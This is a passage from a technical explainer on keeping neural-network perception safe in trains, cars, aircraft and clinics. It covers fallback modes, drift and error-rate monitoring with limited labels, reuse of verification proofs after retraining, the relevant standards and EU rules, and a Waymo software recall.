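| Car on a motorway | Hand over to the driver, slow down, pull over | Traffic behind, little time, need to see the road |
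| Aircraft on approach | Abandon the landing and climb, or switch to other navigation equipment | Fuel, and the same alarm on the next attempt |
| Clinic | Send the image to a doctor | Doctors' time, urgent cases |

A train comes closest to having a simple safe state, which is standing still, because signals keep other trains away from it. But a freight train braking at 0.5 m/s² needs 67 seconds and about 1.1 kilometres to stop from 120 km/h. If an alarm reports a tree 500 metres ahead, braking reduces the force of the collision but does not prevent it.

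A car on a motorway can stop much faster, but a stationary car in a traffic lane is itself a hazard. A distracted driver might need ten seconds to take over, and at 130 km/h the car covers about 360 metres in that time. If there is a hard shoulder, pulling onto it avoids both problems, but the car has to find it, possibly with the same camera that caused the alarm.

An aircraft cannot stop in flight. Abandoning a landing is routine for a trained crew, but pilots could not do it for every doubtful image. Dario and colleagues tested three runway monitors, which together rejected about 41 percent of images. When such monitors rejected an image, a landing system would have to discard the camera-based result and continue with other instruments, if it had any that were accurate enough. Even a brief interruption can be dangerous for an unmanned aircraft that is avoiding a collision. Leino and colleagues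 therefore correct the network's output instead of raising an error and stopping the computation, which would leave the aircraft without advice.

A clinic can tolerate far more alarms than the train can. At the rates Gogulapati measured for the entropy monitor on CIFAR-10, about 150 of every 1,000 scans would go to a doctor. Many hospitals might accept that because doctors would otherwise read all of them. On the train, the same monitor would raise thousands of false alarms an hour. The clinic's safe state also has a time limit, because a scan of a suspected stroke cannot wait until the afternoon as a routine X-ray can.

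### Systems without a safe state

Lohn argues that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which warns that an image looks unfamiliar, is not good enough. The warning is directly useful if the system can fall back on a safe mode, as when a driver-assistance system hands control to a person. As automation increases, nobody may be ready to take over, and the warning loses much of its value. Lohn adds that it also gives little information about how the network will behave on the image.

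The objection is convincing against a detector that only raises an alarm, but less so against a complete system, because most machines can switch to a degraded mode, in which they do less or work more slowly, instead of stopping. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the freight train that needs 1.1 kilometres to stop from 120 km/h needs only about 70 metres from 30 km/h. At the lower speed, the camera has to recognise only nearby obstacles, which appear larger in the image. In the design by Peleska and colleagues, fixed rules decide when the train slows down and when it returns to normal speed. Engineers can verify those rules with conventional methods, which they cannot do for the network. If the obstacle detector fails altogether, a person can drive the train manually or by remote control.

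Another option, which Lohn suggests, is to give the camera less influence when its output is doubtful and rely more on radar or lidar, which measures distances with laser light. He points out that the system then depends on fewer components. On the invented train, the radar alone would miss 0.072 obstacles an hour, compared with 0.00011 for the camera and radar together if their misses are independent. If fog made the camera useless a tenth of the time, the average hazard rate would therefore rise almost seventyfold, unless the train also slowed down.

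Operators can also narrow the operational design domain (ODD) so that difficult conditions arise less often. Peleska and colleagues, for example, limit their case to freight and metro trains. They regard driverless high-speed passenger trains in open surroundings as impossible to certify for now, because they know of no obstacle detection reliable enough above 120 km/h. A train with a narrower ODD still needs a fallback. If it may run only in clear weather but meets fog halfway through its journey, it has to slow down or stop safely in conditions outside its ODD.

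## Following a deployed network over time

Slowing down in fog protects the driverless train on a single journey, but its operator also needs to know whether the network's error rate has changed since release. A network that mislabeled one image in a thousand at release could mislabel two in a thousand a year later because of a worn lens and new buildings beside the track. A runtime monitor checks one image at a time and doesn't measure the error rate. If it misses the additional errors, the rate can double while the number of alarms hardly changes.

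### Comparing recent images with earlier ones

A drift test compares a recent window of data with a reference window, usually recorded around the time of the acceptance test. It can compare properties of the images, such as brightness, or scores from the network, such as softmax confidence. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common choice, measures the largest gap between the two windows:

$$D=\max_s\,\lvert F_{\text{recent}}(s)-F_{\text{reference}}(s)\rvert$$

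Here *F*(*s*) is the share of images in a window with a score of *s* or less. If 4 percent of the reference images and 9 percent of the recent ones have a confidence of 0.99 or less, *D* is at least 0.05. For two windows of *n* independent images each, *D* exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/*n*) by chance in 5 percent of comparisons.

The train takes 36,000 images an hour, which would put this limit at 0.010. But if every run of 50 neighbouring images counts as one image, *n* is only 720 and the limit rises to 0.072, which thick fog would still easily exceed.

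A doubling of the error rate from 0.1 to 0.2 percent is much harder to detect, because only one more image in a thousand goes wrong. If the scores of the other images stay the same, *D* is at most 0.001, and each window would need about 3.7 million independent images for a gap that small to reach the limit. Fresh snow, by contrast, may change the scores of nearly all images even if the network handles it well.

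Frequent testing adds false alarms. An hourly test with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time raises more than one a day on average. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) therefore recommends a warning only when a chosen measure of error has risen significantly. Its tests keep the overall chance of a false alarm below a set limit even if the operator checks continuously, and they remain valid as conditions change.

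### How long a doubling stays hidden

Measuring errors directly requires labels. Suppose people label 13,000 independent images from the train. At the old error rate of 0.1 percent, they find 13 errors on average, and at twice that rate they find 26. If the operator raises an alarm at 20 errors or more, the test detects a doubling about 90 percent of the time and gives a false alarm about 4 percent of the time.

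The camera takes 13,000 images in 22 minutes, but 13,000 independent images have to come from many different journeys. Labelling them at five seconds each takes 18 hours.

The old rate is uncertain too. The acceptance test found 20 errors in 20,000 images, which is consistent with any true rate from about 0.06 to 0.15 percent. If the true rate had been 0.15 percent all along, this alarm would go off about half the time.

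Missed obstacles take longer to count. If each miss lasts for the whole approach, detecting a rise in the miss rate from 0.15 to 0.3 percent requires about 8,700 approaches. At 7.2 obstacles an hour, one train needs 50 days of continuous running to collect them, and a hundred trains need half a day. The wait is longer for a better network. If a network that missed one obstacle in 7,200, the SIL 1 limit with the radar's help, doubled its miss rate, detecting the change would take a single train about a year and a half.

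In *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), the average delay in detecting a rise in error grows with the inverse square of the rise, so a rise half as large takes about four times as long to detect. The paper's experiment used a rise of about 16 percentage points, which is 160 times the rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent.

The number of labelled images needed to estimate the reference rate also depends on the statistical method. Hoeffding's inequality, a simple bound that holds for any error rate, needs about 1.5 million to estimate it to within 0.1 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. Methods that use the fact that errors are rare need far fewer.

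### Adding unlabelled images

An operator has far more unlabelled images than labelled ones. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use both. A second network labels all the images, and people label a small random sample. In its simplest form, the estimated error rate is

$$\hat R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde\ell_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\ell_i-\tilde\ell_i)$$

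The first sum covers the *N* unlabelled images, and *ℓ̃* is 1 where the second network disagrees with the deployed one. The second sum covers the *n* images that people labelled, and *ℓ* is 1 where the deployed network is wrong. Suppose the two networks disagree on 0.7 percent of the unlabelled images and 0.5 percent of the labelled ones, and the deployed network is wrong on 0.1 percent of the labelled ones. The estimated error rate is then 0.7 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.3 percent. This estimate is correct on average however poor the second network is, because the labelled sample measures that network's mistakes. A poor second network makes the estimate noisier, but the method can give its labels less weight.

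The monitor raises an alarm when a lower confidence limit on the average error since deployment exceeds an upper limit on the original error by more than a set tolerance. Zhang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 photographs with gradually increasing noise, using one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step. The true average error passed the permitted level at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and one that used only the labelled images did so at about step 800. A third, which used no labels, raised no alarm during the experiment.

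The saving was therefore about 40 labels out of 200. The experiment also allowed a false alarm in up to 25 percent of runs, a rate that a railway might find too high if each alarm led to weeks of investigation.

Averaging over the whole time since deployment also hides recent changes. If the train's network worked normally for 1,000 days before its error rate doubled, the average would take another 111 days to rise by a tenth. Zhang and colleagues chose this average because they wanted to detect lasting deterioration. An operator worried about a sudden change, such as a badly fitted lens, would need to average over a recent period instead.

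Methods that work without labels must assume something about how the network's outputs relate to its errors. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes a test of this kind, designed to ignore harmless changes and control false alarms. Zhang and colleagues object that such guarantees depend on the deployed network's calibration, which is hard to check without labels.

### Choosing which images to label

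Importance sampling lets operators learn more from each label. *DeepSample* (2024) covers methods that select a small share of operational images for labelling. These methods are designed to give an accuracy estimate that is correct on average and varies little, and to expose as many errors as possible.

Suppose the train has recorded a million independent images with 1,000 errors, of which 800 are among the 10,000 images with the lowest confidence. People can label 4,000 images. If they label *n*ₕ images in group *h* and find *k*ₕ errors, and the group makes up a share *W*ₕ of all images, the estimated error rate is

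$$\hat m=\sum_h W_h\,\frac{k_h}{n_h}$$

A plain random sample of 4,000 images would contain about four errors, and an estimate of the total number of errors based on it would typically be off by about 500. Labelling 500 low-confidence images and 3,500 others would find about 40 errors, and the estimate would typically be off by about 270. A plain random sample would need roughly 14,000 labels to be as precise.

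Dividing the labels equally between the groups would reveal about 160 errors, which is better for retraining, but the typical error of the estimate would rise to about 320. Each error found in the high-confidence group represents hundreds of others, so a precise estimate needs many labels there. If the operator labelled only low-confidence images, they would miss an increase in confident errors.

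### Replacing the labeller with rules

Guerriero, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing operational accuracy of CNN-based image classifiers using an oracle surrogate*, try to estimate accuracy without any labels from operation. An oracle, in software testing, is whatever decides if an answer is correct. Their surrogate, ICOS, replaces it with three sets of rules:

- People write rules about where an image came from. For example, a camera pointed at a garden should not report an aeroplane.
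- A program derives rules from the training images, such as which pixels are usually dark in a handwritten 7.
- Another program learns which patterns of softmax values normally accompany correct answers.

An answer that breaks any rule counts as an error, and the share of answers that break none is the estimated accuracy. The researchers tested ICOS on twelve networks. They plot the average estimation errors without listing them, but the detection and false alarm rates they report imply roughly these values for the version with the more detailed human rules:

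| Images | True accuracy of the networks | Error of the accuracy estimate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 96 to 97 percent | 0.2 points or less |
| CIFAR-10 | 63 to 70 percent | 3 to 6 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 52 to 58 percent | 3 to 7 points |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 58 to 66 percent | 13 to 20 points |

The results for digits look excellent in large part because of the human-written rules. In the experiment, each digit came from one of three input forms, and ICOS had been given the digits that each form allowed. The rules that programs derived caught only 13 percent of the errors on digits. A railway has no such form to indicate whether the next image shows an obstacle.

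The estimates are also accurate partly because ICOS's mistakes cancel out. On one digit network, it missed 22 percent of the errors and wrongly rejected 0.75 percent of the correct answers, which happened to be nearly the same number of images. With the same rates on the train's network, ICOS would estimate an error rate of 0.83 percent instead of the true 0.1 percent. If the true rate doubled, the estimate would rise only to 0.91 percent.

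In a related experiment, Guerriero and colleagues used automatic checks to decide when people should label a sample. They ran a digit classifier for eight rounds and swapped the labels 2 and 7 from the fourth round on, which reduced its true accuracy from 86 to 70 percent. SelfChecker, the monitor that compares a network's inner layers with its answer, still gave an estimate of 87 percent and never triggered labelling. A surrogate with rules about the form of the input gave an estimate of 68 percent. People then labelled 500 images, which gave an estimate of 71 percent, and retraining raised the accuracy to 89 percent by the seventh round.

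This surrogate detected the swap because 2 and 7 belonged to different forms. A rule can reveal only changes that contradict it. The human rules in the ICOS experiments didn't separate 6 and 8, so ICOS did as badly as SelfChecker when Guerriero and colleagues swapped those digits.

### What survives an update

If the error rate has risen, the developers will probably retrain the network. The railway may also want to use the same network on a new line with tunnels. Either change can invalidate earlier evidence. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) examines how much of a mathematical proof the developers can reuse after such a change.

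The original proof shows that every input in a set *D*_in leads to an output in a safe set *D*_out. It stores a range of possible activations *S*ᵢ for each layer and shows that the next layer, *g*ᵢ₊₁, always leads from one range into the next:

$$g_{i+1}(x)\in S_{i+1}\quad\text{for every }x\in S_i$$

The last range lies within *D*_out. If the network stays the same but the set of inputs grows, the developers only have to show that the new inputs also end up inside the stored range at some layer, because the old proof applies from that layer on.

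Cheng and Yan give an example with two inputs between −1 and 1 and a stored range of 0 to 12 for a unit in the second layer. If the inputs can reach 1.1, a quick calculation gives an upper bound of 12.4, outside the stored range. An exact calculation gives a maximum of 6.2, so the old proof still holds. The exact method is slow on a large network, but here it has to cover only two layers.

Another approach uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the output can change for a given change in the input. Suppose the old outputs lie between 1 and 8, outputs from −10 to 10 are safe, and the constant is 100. If every new input is within 0.02 of an old one, the output can change by at most 2, so it stays between −1 and 10. At a distance of 0.03, the output might reach 11, and the developers would need another method.

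After retraining a network, developers have to check that each new layer still maps its old range of inputs into the old range for the next layer. They can check all the layers at the same time. If a layer's outputs no longer fit, the developers can enlarge the range for those outputs and see if the old range at a later layer still contains the result. In the worst case, they have to repeat the whole proof.

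Cheng and Yan tested this on a one-tenth-scale model car that used a camera to follow a track. Checking a wider set of inputs took between 0.16 and 5.3 percent of the time the original check took. Checking a retrained network took between 4 and 38 percent, counting only the slowest of the parallel checks. But the proofs covered only the last part of the network, and they kept the earlier layers fixed during retraining. If those layers had changed, the same activations could have represented a different scene.

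A reused proof also adds no evidence about accuracy. For the train, the rest of the evidence would fare roughly as follows:

| Evidence | Same network on a new line | Retrained network on the old line |
|---|---|---|
| Measured error rate | Valid for the old line; the new line needs its own test | Needs a new test |
| Thresholds and activation ranges of monitors | Need testing on images from the new line | Need fitting and testing again |
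| Reference window for drift tests | Needs recordings from the new line | Stored images remain usable, but the new network must process them again |
| Hazard analysis | Needs a review of tunnels and other new hazards | Usually remains valid if the network's task is unchanged |

The developers can compare two versions by running both on stored recordings and labelling only the images on which they disagree. With two classes, exactly one version is right on each of those images. If the versions disagree on 2,000 of a million images, labelling those 2,000 takes under three hours and gives the exact difference in their number of errors on the million. This comparison misses the errors that both versions make, so a claim about the new version's overall error rate still needs the full number of test images.

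### Guidance and binding duties

Cheng and Yan write that the standard UL 4600 and ISO/TR 4804, a technical report on automated driving, both suggest monitoring a system for abnormal cases after release. The monitoring can take place in the vehicle or later from recordings, and developers should use the cases to improve the network.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a car works as built but its abilities are insufficient. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), the standard calls for safety measures throughout a system's life. ISO/PAS 8800, a newer specification for AI in road vehicles, complements ISO 21448 and ISO 26262.

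Operators should not monitor only the parts with an automotive safety integrity level. In one example, a car allows hands-off driving if its perception system classifies the road as suitable. The ISO 26262 analysis assigned no level to a wrong activation, because the driver remains responsible. The ISO 21448 analysis still found a hazard that could cause severe injuries, and required an assessment of the remaining risk.

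These documents are voluntary unless a law, an approval authority or a contract requires them. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has started proposing rules, which are not binding until it adopts them. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the agency opened a three-month consultation on trustworthy AI and planned a second proposal for 2026. EASA describes the first proposal as detailed specifications that respond to the EU's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that the framework initially prevents continuous learning in safety-related systems. A network would therefore stay fixed in service, and each improvement would arrive as a new version that engineers can check.

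The AI Act is binding law, and its Article 72 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout the systems' lifetime, following a written plan. But *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Act also leaves most requirements for trains, cars and aircraft to the laws of each sector, so Article 72 would not bind the train's developers directly.

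### A recall after two collisions

In the United States, a federal regulation known as Part 573 already requires manufacturers to report safety defects. Waymo submitted one such report, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, on 16 February 2024. It covers the driving software of 444 vehicles and lists the share with the defect as 100 percent, since every vehicle with that software had the same weakness.

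FOX 26 Houston's *Waymo recalls over 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* (2025) reports that Waymo issued the recall after two minor collisions in Arizona. Waymo said that a software error could make its cars wrongly predict the movement of a towed vehicle. The recall applied to software older than the 20 December 2023 release, which came out eight weeks before Waymo filed the recall report.

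The error was in predicting how an object would move, so a test on single labelled images would not have measured it. A drift test would probably not have found it either, because towed vehicles are rare and two collisions hardly change an average error rate. Waymo learned of the problem from the collisions.

Regulators also look for patterns across incidents. In May 2024, NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, opened an investigation into the same generation of Waymo's software, based on 22 incidents. These included 17 crashes, with no reported injuries. The information came partly from crash reports under the agency's Standing General Order 2021-01 and partly from public sources. The cars had hit objects including gates, chains and parked vehicles. According to FOX 26 Houston, officials said several of the collisions involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be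 expected to avoid".
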